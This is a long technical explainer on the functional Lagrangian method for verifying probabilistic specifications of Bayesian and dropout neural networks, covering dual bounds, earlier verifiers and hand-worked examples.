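# Functional Lagrangians for verifying probabilistic specifications of neural networks

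## Verification by upper bounds, and networks with random outputs

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. A typical requirement is that an image classifier keeps its label when each pixel changes by no more than some small amount. Interest in proof grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that a person hardly notices but that make the network give a wrong answer. A failed search for such inputs is weak evidence that none exist. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) point out in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that several training schemes that seemed to make networks robust later broke under stronger attacks.

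Most verifiers assume a deterministic network, which always returns the same output for the same input. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021), a paper from DeepMind, introduced the functional Lagrangian for networks and inputs that involve chance, where the requirement concerns a distribution of outputs. The method generalises Lagrangian relaxation, a standard optimisation tool that earlier verifiers used on deterministic networks.

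### Proof by an upper bound

Verification becomes an optimisation problem when the requirement is written as an inequality, ψ(output) ≤ 0, where ψ measures how far an output breaks the requirement. For a classifier, ψ can be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. The requirement holds for every permitted input exactly when the maximum of ψ over those inputs is at most zero.

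Finding that maximum exactly is NP-hard, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows extremely fast with the size of the network. But a proof needs only an upper bound on the maximum that is at most zero. Attack algorithms provide lower bounds, one from each bad input they find. The true maximum lies between the best lower bound and the best upper bound, and the gap between them is the usual measure of how good a verifier is.

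A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one. Complete verifiers search the input space exhaustively, using logic solvers or mixed-integer programming, but they can take time exponential in the size of the network and typically cannot run on the graphics processors that make deep learning fast. Verifiers that compute an upper bound are sound and usually incomplete. When such a verifier fails to certify a property, the property may be false, or it may be true but the bound too loose to prove it.

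One way to avoid loose bounds is to train the network so that its bounds are tight, but this does not help with a network that already exists. Dathathri and colleagues instead worked on verification-agnostic networks, which were not trained to be easy to verify. They argue that production training pipelines are often hard to modify, and that some training methods produce networks that resist attacks well in practice but are difficult to verify.

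Nearly all upper-bound methods start from activation bounds, which are proven lower and upper limits on each layer's activations. Interval arithmetic computes these bounds with the least computation. It puts the input range through the first layer, uses the resulting range as the input to the second, and continues to the output. Methods that work forward through the network this way are called bound propagation methods. Their weakness is easy to see on a very small network.

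### Lagrangian relaxation by hand

Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1. The first layer copies x into two hidden units, so that a₁ = x and a₂ = x. The second layer applies the ReLU function, relu(a) = max(a, 0), to each unit and subtracts:

output = relu(a₁) − relu(a₂).

Both units hold the same number, so the output is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 because it bounds each unit separately, without using the fact that they are equal. Since a₁ and a₂ each lie between −1 and 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the bound on the output is 1 − 0 = 1.

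Lagrangian relaxation keeps some of that information. It treats x, a₁ and a₂ as three free variables, each confined to the range from −1 to 1, and attaches a price to any breach of the constraints that link them. The prices, θ₁ and θ₂, are the Lagrange multipliers. The quantity to maximise is now

relu(a₁) − relu(a₂) + θ₁(x − a₁) + θ₂(x − a₂).

In any real run of the network, a₁ and a₂ both equal x, so both penalty terms are zero and the expression equals the output. The maximum over all three free variables covers every real run as well as many impossible ones, so it is at least as large as the true maximum. This property, called weak duality, holds for every choice of θ₁ and θ₂.

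The second benefit is that the variables come apart. Collecting the terms that contain x, a₁ and a₂ gives separate maximisations:

- over x: (θ₁ + θ₂)x, whose maximum is |θ₁ + θ₂|;
- over a₁: relu(a₁) − θ₁a₁, whose maximum is the largest of θ₁, 0 and 1 − θ₁;
- over a₂: −relu(a₂) − θ₂a₂, whose maximum is the largest of θ₂, 0 and −1 − θ₂.

The last two maximisations are easy because each function consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, so only the points −1, 0 and 1 need checking. Together they form the hidden layer's problem, and the maximisation over x is the input's problem. The dual bound is the sum of the maxima.

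| θ₁ | θ₂ | Maximum over x | Maximum over a₁ | Maximum over a₂ | Dual bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| ½ | −½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

With both multipliers at zero, the bound is the same as the one from interval arithmetic. Poorly chosen multipliers can give a bound of 4, which is valid but useless. The lowest bound any choice can give is ½, because the larger of θ₁ and 1 − θ₁ is never below ½ and the other two maxima are never negative. If the requirement is that the output stay at or below 0.6, the relaxation can prove it but interval arithmetic cannot. If the limit is 0.25, the requirement is still true, but no pair of multipliers proves it.

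The remaining gap arises because the penalty is proportional to the mismatch. At the best multipliers, the maximum over a₁ occurs at both a₁ = 1 and a₁ = −1, while a₂ is 0. Raising θ₁ lowers the objective at a₁ = 1 but raises it at a₁ = −1, and lowering θ₁ does the reverse, so no choice of θ₁ can discourage both mismatches at once. Berrada and colleagues address this limitation by replacing the linear penalty with an arbitrary function of the activations. Weak duality still holds, and a curved function can penalise mismatches in both directions.

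### The 2018 and 2020 verifiers

The scheme above is close to the one that Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) built for networks of any depth in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. They gave each layer two sets of multipliers, one for the weighted sum and one for the activation function, so that each maximisation over an activation function involved a single number and had a closed-form solution for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units. The search for good multipliers is then an unconstrained convex problem, and a simple descent method can stop at any time and still give a valid bound. For ReLU networks, the best bound equals that of a linear programming relaxation Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017, but the new method was more general and faster. With 300 seconds for each combination of test image and target label, it produced nearly tight bounds for classifiers with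 smooth activation functions, as long as pixels moved by no more than two steps on the usual scale of 256. It also gave what the team believed to be the first non-trivial verified bounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, though they described the quality of that model as rather poor. At larger perturbations, networks trained to optimise the verification bound still did better.

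In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues addressed the looseness of linear relaxations by describing each ReLU unit, with input z and output y, by the inequalities y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) ≤ 0. Together these make y equal the larger of 0 and z. Multipliers on quadratic constraints lead to a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices that captures relations between pairs of units. Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang had shown in 2018 that this relaxation is much tighter than the linear one, but standard solvers needed memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of activations, around 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 of them. The 2020 solver needs memory proportional to the number of activations. It restates the dual as a problem about the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, and estimates the corresponding eigenvector by repeated passes through the network, without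 storing the matrix. Only the final certificate requires an exact eigenvalue computation.

For a convolutional network trained against attacks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Dathathri and colleagues raised the verified accuracy from 0.4% to 87.8% at a perturbation of 0.1 per pixel. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change. The network still classified 95.2% of the images correctly under an attack, so about 7% were neither verified nor successfully attacked. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation of 2/255, verified accuracy for a network of the same architecture rose from 5.8% to 39.6%, compared with 53.0% accuracy under attack. Some convolutional instances took up to three hours each on one graphics processor, and the bounds loosened as networks grew. A larger CIFAR-10 network reached 32.8% verified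 accuracy, compared with 64.0% under attack. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) extends this work to larger networks, with experiments on models of over 65,000 neurons. It brings semidefinite tightness into bound propagation for perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

### Networks that predict by averaging

Both of these verifiers treat the network's weights as fixed numbers. In a Bayesian neural network (BNN), each weight instead follows a probability distribution, the posterior, which expresses how uncertain the weight remains after training. In the BNNs that Berrada and colleagues study, each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution with its own mean and spread. A simpler source of randomness is dropout, the practice of switching off randomly chosen units. Dropout was first used only in training, but an MC-dropout network also uses it at prediction time. Running either kind of network twice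 on the same input will generally give two different outputs.

To turn these outputs into a prediction, the network averages probabilities. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per label, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits y₁, y₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(y)ᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / (exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) + …).

The softmax turns logits of 4 and 0, for example, into 0.982 and 0.018. The largest softmax value serves as the network's confidence in its answer. A stochastic network computes the softmax for each random draw of the weights and averages the results. If half of the draws give logits of 4 and 0 and the other half give 0 and 4, each draw is 98% confident, but the averaged prediction is 50% for each label. Disagreement between draws lowers the confidence, which is the main reason for using such networks on inputs that may be unlike the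 training data. In practice the average is taken over a finite number of draws, but Berrada and colleagues state their requirements for the exact expected value, which the finite average approaches as the number of draws grows.

A verifier for deterministic networks could, in principle, handle a random network by treating the weights as additional inputs and taking the worst case over them. The resulting bound is sound, since an average can never exceed the largest value, but it is very often worthless. Consider a classifier with two labels and 100 input features, all equal to 1. The logit of the first label is the sum of 100 random weights, and the logit of the second is 0. Each weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, with its distribution cut off at three standard deviations, so it lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The sum has a standard deviation of about 1 and is symmetric around 0, so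 the averaged softmax of the first label is exactly 0.5. The worst case sets every weight to 0.3, which gives a logit of 30 and a bound of almost 1.

The worst case sets all 100 weights to 0.3. The logit is then 30, and the softmax falls short of 1 by about one part in ten trillion. This single combination determines the bound, although the probability that all 100 weights are even positive is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. The averaged confidence here is below 0.6 by a wide margin, but the worst-case method cannot prove it. The gap widens with more weights, because the largest possible sum grows in proportion to their number, while the sum's typical size grows only with the square root.

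Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, faced the same difficulty in models that draw a random Gaussian vector for each output. An extreme draw can make such a model's output meaningless, so a guarantee that covers every draw is usually vacuous. They instead required the output to satisfy a linear constraint with high probability, for every input in a given range. Their proof restricts the random vector to a box and applies the 2018 dual there, which yields an upper bound on the output that is linear in the random vector. The probability that a linear function of a Gaussian vector exceeds a threshold has an exact formula. Adding the probability that the vector falls outside the box gives a valid upper bound on the probability of a violation. They tested the method on a small network that predicts cumulative distribution functions from a few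 known points, and computed limits that its predictions respect with 99% probability. The guarantee concerns how often an output violates the constraint, so it does not bound an averaged softmax. It also does not cover networks with random weights in every layer, because the randomness enters only at the first layer.

### Authorship and versions

Eight researchers at DeepMind wrote the paper that addressed those cases. Leonard Berrada is the first author, and M. Pawan Kumar, the last, was also at the University of Oxford. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Robert Stanforth and Sven Gowal had worked on the 2018 dual verifier, and Dvijotham had also worked on the semidefinite one with Sumanth Dathathri, Rudy Bunel and Jonathan Uesato. The team posted the first version on 18 February 2021 as *Verifying Probabilistic Specifications with Functional Lagrangians*. The revised version of 17 November 2021 is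 titled *Make Sure You're Unsure: A Framework for Verifying Probabilistic Specifications*, and the team presented it under that title as a poster at NeurIPS 2021, a major machine learning conference. The code is in DeepMind's public jax_verify library, which also contains the semidefinite solver from 2020.

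## What a probabilistic specification says

For stochastic networks, Berrada and colleagues place their requirements on the distribution of outputs. The general form of a probabilistic specification is

for every p₀ in P₀: ψ(φ(p₀)) ≤ 0.

- p₀ is a probability distribution over inputs, and P₀ is the set of input distributions that the guarantee must cover.
- φ is the network. For one fixed input it produces a distribution over logits. φ(p₀) is the distribution of the logits when the input is also random and follows p₀.
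- ψ converts an output distribution into one number, which is positive when the distribution breaks the requirement.

The network must be a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function. The weights and biases may be random, as long as they are independent across layers.

In all the examples below, ψ is the expected value of some penalty c(y) over the outputs y, sometimes minus a fixed limit. Probabilities are a special case. If c(y) is 1 when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of a collision, and ψ can be that probability minus the highest tolerable one.

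P₀ determines how much control an adversary has over the input. A point mass, or Dirac distribution, puts all its probability on one input. If P₀ contains a point mass for each image within some distance of a photograph, the guarantee covers an adversary who picks any of these images. If P₀ contains a single noise distribution, the guarantee covers a sensor with known noise and no adversary. In the intermediate case, P₀ contains a family of noise distributions. The noise is then random, but its exact distribution is unknown, so the guarantee must hold for the worst one in the family.

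A family of distributions makes the requirement easier than the adversarial one only if it leaves out the worst point masses. A family containing every distribution on a range includes the point mass at the worst input, so its requirement is no easier than the adversarial one on that range. Requiring zero-mean noise excludes every point mass except the one at zero. Suppose a deterministic classifier has two labels with logits 2ω and 0, where ω is noise between −1 and 1. The confidence in the first label is 1/(1 + exp(−2ω)), which an adversary can raise to 0.88 by setting ω = 1. Zero-mean noise can't raise the expected confidence above 0.53, because the line 0.53 + 0.41ω lies above the confidence curve everywhere between −1 and 1 and averages 0.53 under such noise. If the limit on confidence is 0.6, the classifier meets the requirement for zero-mean noise but not the adversarial one.

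### Five requirements in this form

Berrada and colleagues wrote out five specifications and tested three of them. In the table, sᵢ is the softmax probability of label i, E is the expected value and H is entropy.

| Requirement | Input distributions in P₀ | Must be at most 0 | Tested in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classification, correct label i | Point masses on all images within ε of a given image | E[sⱼ − sᵢ] for every j ≠ i | Yes, on BNNs |
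| Robust OOD detection | Point masses on all images within ε of an OOD image | E[sᵢ] − p_max for every label i | Yes, on BNNs and MC-dropout networks |
| OOD detection under a family of noise distributions | An OOD image plus noise from any member of the family | E[sᵢ] − p_max for every label i | Yes, on a deterministic network |
| Entropy that rises with input noise | Pairs of zero-mean noise distributions, one weaker and one stronger | E[H] under weaker noise − E[H] under stronger noise | No |
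| Reconstruction by a variational autoencoder | Point masses on a set of images | Expected squared error − τ | No |

**Robust classification.** For any nearby image the adversary picks, the averaged probability of each wrong label j must not exceed that of the correct label i, so E[sⱼ − sᵢ] ≤ 0. The published formula reverses the two terms, giving E[sᵢ − sⱼ] ≤ 0. This looks like a misprint, since the stated aim is correct classification. If there are two labels and the correct one has an averaged probability of 0.9, the published expression equals 0.8, which would count as a violation, whereas E[sⱼ − sᵢ] equals −0.8.

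The average is over softmax values rather than logits, and the two averages can favour different labels. Suppose three equally likely draws of the weights put the correct logit ahead of the wrong one by 2, 2 and −10. The averaged logits favour the wrong label by 2, but the averaged softmax gives the correct label a probability of 0.59, so the network's actual prediction is correct.

**Robust OOD detection.** Here p_max is a threshold that the confidence in any label must not exceed. The specification again averages over draws before taking the maximum over labels, so draws that would each break the threshold can meet it on average if their most confident labels differ.

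**A family of noise distributions.** In this test, the noise ω on each pixel had to satisfy two conditions. It stayed between −ε and ε, and it was sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which means that

E[exp(tω)] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) for every number t.

The inequality limits how heavy the tails can be and forces the mean to be zero, since with a nonzero mean it would fail for small t of one sign. Berrada and colleagues set ε to 0.04 and σ to 0.1. At these values the tail condition only adds the requirement that the mean be zero, because Hoeffding's lemma implies that any zero-mean noise between −0.04 and 0.04 is already sub-Gaussian with parameter 0.04.

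Their derivation also assumes that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Without this assumption, the noise could be the worst perturbation of the whole image half of the time and its exact negative the other half, and it would still have mean zero at every pixel. Real sensors can break either assumption, since a constant colour cast has a non-zero mean and a smudge on the lens affects neighbouring pixels together. Berrada and colleagues warn that a poor model of the uncertainty can lead users to overestimate how reliable a system is.

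**Entropy that rises with input noise.** Noisier inputs should, on average, make the network less certain, as measured by the entropy of its prediction, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally probable. Because this requirement compares two runs of the network, it fits the general form only if two copies of the network are treated as one larger network that takes a pair of noisy images and outputs a pair of predictions. The published inequality is reversed here too, and would require higher entropy under the weaker noise.

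Even with the sign corrected, a sensible network can violate this requirement. If it splits its probability equally between the labels on the clean image, its entropy is at the maximum, so noise can only lower it. The specification therefore suits images that the network classifies confidently.

**Reconstruction error.** A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short random code and rebuilds the image from it. Its encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, and its decoder receives a sample from that distribution. The specification requires the expected squared difference between the original and rebuilt images to be at most τ for every image in a set. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues considered a version without randomness, in which the code could be any point near the encoder's mean. To fit the random version into the general form, the network has to copy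 the original image to its output, because ψ receives only the output distribution and has to compare the two images.

### Three claims about a Bayesian network

"Robust" can mean at least three things for a Bayesian network. Let w be one draw of all the weights, T a set of inputs, and S the set of acceptable outputs.

- *Probabilistic safety* is the probability that a draw w gives an acceptable output on every input in T.
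- *Per-input safety* is the smallest probability, over the inputs in T, that a draw w gives an acceptable output on that input.
- *Averaged correctness* holds if the averaged softmax ranks the correct label highest on every input in T.

Probabilistic safety and per-input safety differ in whether the attacker knows which weights were drawn. Probabilistic safety suits a system that draws its weights once and keeps them, because an attacker can study those weights and search all of T for an input on which they fail. Per-input safety suits a system that draws new weights after the attacker has committed to an input. Averaged correctness applies when the system averages over draws, as Bayesian networks normally do.

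A small example shows how much the three can differ. It has two labels, two inputs and two equally likely draws, and each entry is the softmax probability of the correct label.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw A | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Draw B | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Draw A fails on input 1 and draw B fails on input 2. No draw is right on both inputs, so probabilistic safety is 0. Half of the draws are right on each input, so per-input safety is 0.5. The averaged prediction is correct on both inputs. If every entry were 0.3 lower, the same draws would fail on the same inputs, so neither probability would change. But the averaged prediction would give the correct label a probability of only 0.35 and be wrong on both inputs.

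In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) certify a lower bound on probabilistic safety by finding regions of weights in which every network is safe and adding up their probabilities. They note that probabilistic safety can never exceed per-input safety, since a draw that is safe on every input is safe on each one. A lower bound on probabilistic safety is therefore also a lower bound on per-input safety.

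Probabilistic safety does not automatically certify that the averaged prediction is correct. Suppose that, on every input, the same 90% of draws assign the correct label a probability of 0.51 and the other 10% assign it 0. Probabilistic safety is 0.9, but the averaged prediction gives the correct label only 0.459. It is wrong because most draws are right by a very small margin while a few are badly wrong.

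Adding a margin to S fixes this. Wicker and colleagues show that if S requires an output to exceed a positive number a, the expected output is at least a times the probabilistic safety. This follows from Markov's inequality, which requires the output to be nonnegative, so it applies to softmax probabilities but not, in general, to logits. With ten labels, suppose S requires the correct logit to exceed every other logit by at least 3. The softmax probability of the correct label is then at least 1/(1 + 9·exp(−3)), or 0.69. If probabilistic safety is at least 0.9, the averaged probability of the correct label is at least 0.62, which is more than the other nine labels can have together.

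Berrada and colleagues certify averaged correctness, since their classification specification concerns the averaged softmax. When they compare their work with that of Wicker and colleagues, however, they describe the practical requirement as per-input safety, which they correctly argue is less restrictive than probabilistic safety. The example with 0.51 shows that averaged correctness can fail even when per-input safety and probabilistic safety both hold with 90% probability. The results of the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same networks. Wicker and colleagues compute a probability for each image, whereas Berrada and colleagues count the images on which the averaged prediction is provably correct.

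In an earlier paper from the same Oxford group, *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) estimated probabilistic safety by sampling. They drew weights from the posterior, ran a deterministic verifier on each resulting network, and recorded how often some input in the set changed the softmax output by more than a chosen amount. The standard Chernoff bound requires 738 draws, each with its own verification run, to estimate the true probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Cardelli and colleagues reduced the number with a bound that needs fewer draws when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Unlike the certified bounds of Wicker and colleagues, their guarantee still has a small chance of being wrong, because the draws may be unrepresentative of the posterior.

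### Earlier probabilistic requirements

Before 2021, most work on probabilistic specifications made only one part of the problem random. Two methods kept the network deterministic and made the input random. Berrada and colleagues describe both as covering a P₀ that contains a single distribution, which somewhat understates what the methods can do.

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bounds the probability that random noise on an image changes a classifier's label. It uses existing verifiers to compute a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin between the correct logit and a wrong one. If this function is positive, the classifier scores the correct label above the wrong one. When the noise is independent across pixels, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the function falls below zero. The inequality otherwise requires only a range for the noise on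 each pixel and symmetry around the original value, so the same certificate covers every noise distribution with those properties.

A probabilistic guarantee can allow more noise than a worst-case guarantee because independent noise tends to cancel across pixels, while an adversary can push every pixel in the harmful direction. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image weighted equally in the linear function, a guarantee with 99.99% probability could allow noise about 6.5 times as large as a worst-case guarantee if the linear function stayed fixed. In practice the linear function becomes looser as the noise range grows, and the gains were smaller. Weng and colleagues increased the certified range by 76%, averaged over ten images, for an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 units, and by 11% for a CIFAR network with seven such layers.

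Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, reduce the probabilistic question to a worst-case one. They choose an ellipsoid around the mean input that contains the random input with probability at least p. They then use a semidefinite program to check whether the network maps the whole ellipsoid into the safe set. If it does, the output is safe with probability at least p.

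Their method works for Gaussian inputs, and also when only the mean and covariance are known, in which case Chebyshev's inequality sets the size of the ellipsoid. The certificate then covers every distribution with that mean and covariance, including those with no finite range, but the ellipsoid is larger. For a two-dimensional input and p = 0.95, its radius is about 2.6 times that of the Gaussian one. The method also does poorly when unsafe inputs lie close to the mean. Even if those inputs are very improbable, the ellipsoid has to shrink to exclude them, which lowers the certified probability.

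In their 2018 work on deep probabilistic models, Dvijotham and colleagues require that P(cᵀf(x, z) + d ≥ 0) ≤ ε for every input x in a set. Here f is the model, z is its random vector, c and d define the linear constraint, and ε is the tolerated probability of a violation. This has the form of per-input safety, with z in place of the weights. Their certificate proves something stronger, because for each z one dual bound covers all inputs at once. The certified probability therefore also limits how often a draw of z fails on at least one input in the set.

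Stacking several inputs into one lets the same formula express properties of a whole curve. For a model that should produce increasing functions, x holds two points x₁ ≤ x₂, and the constraint is that f(x₁, z) − f(x₂, z) is negative with high probability. A convexity constraint similarly uses two endpoints and their midpoint. The formulation does not allow random inputs drawn from an uncertain family.

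In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) had already certified that a deterministic classifier's softmax confidence stays low on every image within a small distance of an OOD image. In the general form, this is the case where P₀ consists of point masses and the expected value is the softmax itself. They use interval arithmetic to bound the difference between each pair of logits, and convert these bounds into a bound on confidence. For example, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, a classifier with ten labels can be at most 1/(1 + 9·exp(−1)), or 23%, confident.

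Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that a network's confidence on one photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, stays below 22.7% when each pixel changes by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%. They obtained such guarantees by training the network to keep the interval bounds small. Berrada and colleagues report that this way of computing the bound fails on verification-agnostic networks.

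## The functional dual and why its bound holds

Lagrangian relaxation needs a set of unknowns and constraints that link them. In a deterministic network, the unknowns are the activations, and each layer's activations determine the next layer's. With random weights, the same activations can lead to many different ones in the next layer, so Berrada and colleagues use the distributions of the activations as the unknowns. Their relaxation gives an upper bound on OPT, the largest value of ψ(φ(p₀)) for any p₀ in P₀.

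### Constraints between distributions

Let x₀ be the input, x₁, x₂ and so on the activations of successive layers, and xₙ the logits. Let pₖ be the distribution of xₖ, and let πₖ(y | x) be the probability density of the next activation y when the current one is x. All the randomness in that layer's weights is contained in πₖ. Neighbouring distributions must then satisfy

pₖ₊₁(y) = ∫ πₖ(y | x) pₖ(x) dx for every possible activation y.

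The right-hand side adds up all the ways of reaching y. For dropout, the integral becomes a sum, and for a deterministic layer, πₖ puts all its probability on a single y.

These constraints are linear in the distributions, even though the layers are not linear in the activations. If pₖ is an equal mixture of two distributions, pₖ₊₁ is an equal mixture of the two resulting distributions, whatever activation function the layer applies. In exchange for this linearity, the problem now has infinitely many unknowns.

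There is a separate constraint for every y, and Lagrangian relaxation attaches a multiplier to each constraint. One number for every possible y is simply a function of y, written λₖ₊₁(y). Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and integrating over y gives the penalty

E[λₖ₊₁(y) when x follows pₖ and y follows πₖ(x)] − E[λₖ₊₁(y) when y follows pₖ₊₁].

The penalty is the difference between two averages of λₖ₊₁, one over the activations the layer produces from inputs drawn from pₖ, and one over activations drawn from pₖ₊₁. If these two distributions of activations match, the penalty is zero for every choice of λₖ₊₁.

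### One maximisation per layer

The relaxed objective is ψ(pₙ) plus the penalties for all the layers. Each intermediate distribution appears in two penalties, once as the input of a layer and once as the output of the layer before. Collecting the terms by distribution gives:

- for p₀: the average of λ₁(x₁) when the input follows p₀;
- for each pₖ between the input and the logits: the average over x of Gₖ(x) = E[λₖ₊₁(y)] − λₖ(x), where y follows πₖ(x);
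- for pₙ: ψ(pₙ) − E[λₙ(xₙ)].

The relaxation drops the constraints and maximises over each distribution separately. Each intermediate pₖ can be any distribution on Xₖ, the box of values that the activation bounds allow.

The intermediate distribution pₖ enters the objective only through the average of Gₖ(x). That average can't exceed the maximum of Gₖ over the box, and a point mass at the maximiser attains it. The search over all distributions on the box therefore reduces to a search over single activations.

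The same shortcut is not always available for the input, because P₀ may exclude the point mass in question, as a family of zero-mean noise distributions does. At the output it works whenever ψ is the expected value of some penalty c. For such specifications the dual bound is

g(λ) = max over p₀ in P₀ of E[λ₁(x₁)]
 + the sum, over the intermediate layers, of max over x in Xₖ of Gₖ(x)
 + max over x in Xₙ of c(x) − λₙ(x).

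These are the layer problems. The activation that maximises one layer problem may be one that the previous layer could never produce from its own maximiser. Good multipliers keep such mismatches from raising the bound.

The conference version of the paper defines the set of distributions allowed for pₙ in two ways. The main text allows only the output distributions that the network can produce from P₀, whereas the appendix allows all distributions on Xₙ. The appendix must be right, because under the main text's definition, setting every multiplier to zero would give g(λ) = OPT, making the output problem the original verification problem. The step from distributions to single output values also needs the larger set.

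For a deterministic layer that maps x to h(x), the penalty is λ(h(x)) − λ(x′), where x′ is the proposed next activation. Choosing λ(x) = θᵀx turns this into θᵀ(h(x) − x′), the ordinary Lagrangian penalty. The earlier network that computes relu(a₁) − relu(a₂) from two copies of the same input shows what other functions can add. Its output is always 0, but ordinary multipliers cannot prove a bound below ½. Take instead

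λ(a₁, a₂) = ½a₁ − ½a₂ + (a₁ − a₂)².

When the network runs, both units equal x, so λ is 0 and the input problem contributes nothing. The hidden layer's problem is to maximise ½(|a₁| − |a₂|) − (a₁ − a₂)². Its maximum is 1/16, at a₁ = ¼ and a₂ = 0, because the squared term grows with a mismatch in either direction. This bound of 0.0625 proves that the output stays below 0.25, which no linear multiplier could prove. But the squared term ties a₁ to a₂, so the problem no longer splits into a separate maximisation for each unit.

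Nonlinear penalties had already appeared in optimisation theory. In the first version of their paper, Berrada and colleagues cite work on similar ideas by Nedich and Ozdaglar (2008) and by Feizollahi, Ahmed and Sun (2017). They describe this work as purely theoretical and note that it does not exploit a network's layered structure or handle random layers.

### Why every choice of multipliers is safe

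Weak duality can be proved for this dual without any duality theory. Suppose ψ is the expected value of c(xₙ). Pick any p₀ in P₀ and run the network, so that x₁, …, xₙ are the random activations it really produces. For each multiplier, add and subtract E[λₖ(xₖ)]:

E[c(xₙ)] = E[λ₁(x₁)]
 + (E[λ₂(x₂)] − E[λ₁(x₁)]) + … + (E[λₙ(xₙ)] − E[λₙ₋₁(xₙ₋₁)])
 + (E[c(xₙ)] − E[λₙ(xₙ)]).

Everything on the right cancels except E[c(xₙ)], so the equation holds for any functions with finite averages. Now bound the terms one at a time:

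1. The opening term is at most the maximum of the input problem, because p₀ belongs to P₀.
2. Each middle bracket equals the average of Gₖ(xₖ), since averaging λₖ₊₁ over the next activation, and then over the current one, gives its overall average. The bracket is therefore at most the maximum of Gₖ over Xₖ.
3. The last bracket is the average of c(xₙ) − λₙ(xₙ), so it is at most the maximum of the output problem.

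Adding the three bounds gives E[c(xₙ)] ≤ g(λ). Since p₀ was arbitrary, OPT ≤ g(λ), and any multipliers with g(λ) ≤ 0 prove the specification. This is the soundness half of the paper's Theorem 1. The proof still holds if a verifier replaces a layer's maximum with any upper bound on it.

The proof requires the activations to stay inside the boxes Xₖ with probability 1, because otherwise a maximum over the box may miss values that contribute to the average. An untruncated Gaussian weight violates this condition. The proof also requires each layer's random weights to be independent of those in earlier layers, so that πₖ gives the correct distribution of the next activation given the current one.

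The bound can fail if the layers' random parameters are not independent. For example, suppose two successive layers multiply an input x between 0 and 1 by the same random sign v. The output is v²x = x, so the expected value of relu(output) can reach 1. If the calculation treats the two signs as independent, the output is x or −x with equal probability, and the calculated upper bound is ½, which is too low.

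The same proof also shows how loose the bound is for a given set of multipliers. For any input distribution p₀, the difference between g(λ) and the true E[c(xₙ)] is a sum with one term per layer problem. Each term is the problem's maximum minus the average value of its objective when the network runs on inputs drawn from p₀. The bound is exact only if some input distribution makes every term zero.

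### The multipliers that make the bound exact

The other half of Theorem 1 gives multipliers for which g(λ) = OPT, again when ψ is the expected value of c. They start at the output and work backwards:

λ⋆ₙ(x) = c(x),
λ⋆ₖ(x) = E[λ⋆ₖ₊₁(y)], where y follows πₖ(x).

Thus λ⋆ₖ(x) is the expected final score when the network starts from activation x at layer k. With these multipliers, c(x) − λ⋆ₙ(x) and every Gₖ(x) are zero for all x, so only the input problem is left, which maximises E[λ⋆₁(x₁)] over P₀. This expectation is the expected final score of the whole network, so its maximum is OPT.

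The following network has two random layers and is small enough to work out by hand. The input x lies between 0 and 1. The first layer outputs a = 2x or a = 0 with equal probability, as dropout does when it rescales the units it keeps. The next layer multiplies a by a random sign, so the output y is a or −a with equal probability. The penalty is c(y) = relu(y). Its expected value is half the average of a, or x/2, so OPT is ½. The activation bounds are 0 ≤ a ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ y ≤ 2.

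| λ₁(a) | λ₂(y) | Input problem | Hidden-layer problem | Output problem | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | y/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | relu(y) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a/2 | relu(y) | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

With no multipliers, the bound uses only the range of y. Linear multipliers can lower it to 1 but no further, because the larger of 2 − 2θ and 2θ is at least 1 for every slope θ of λ₂. Choosing λ₂ = relu(y) with λ₁ = 0 removes all the looseness at the output, but the bound is still 1. The hidden-layer problem is then to maximise a/2, and the maximum is at a = 2, although dropout sets a to 0 half of the time. Setting λ₁ = a/2 moves this term to the input problem, where it is averaged over dropout.

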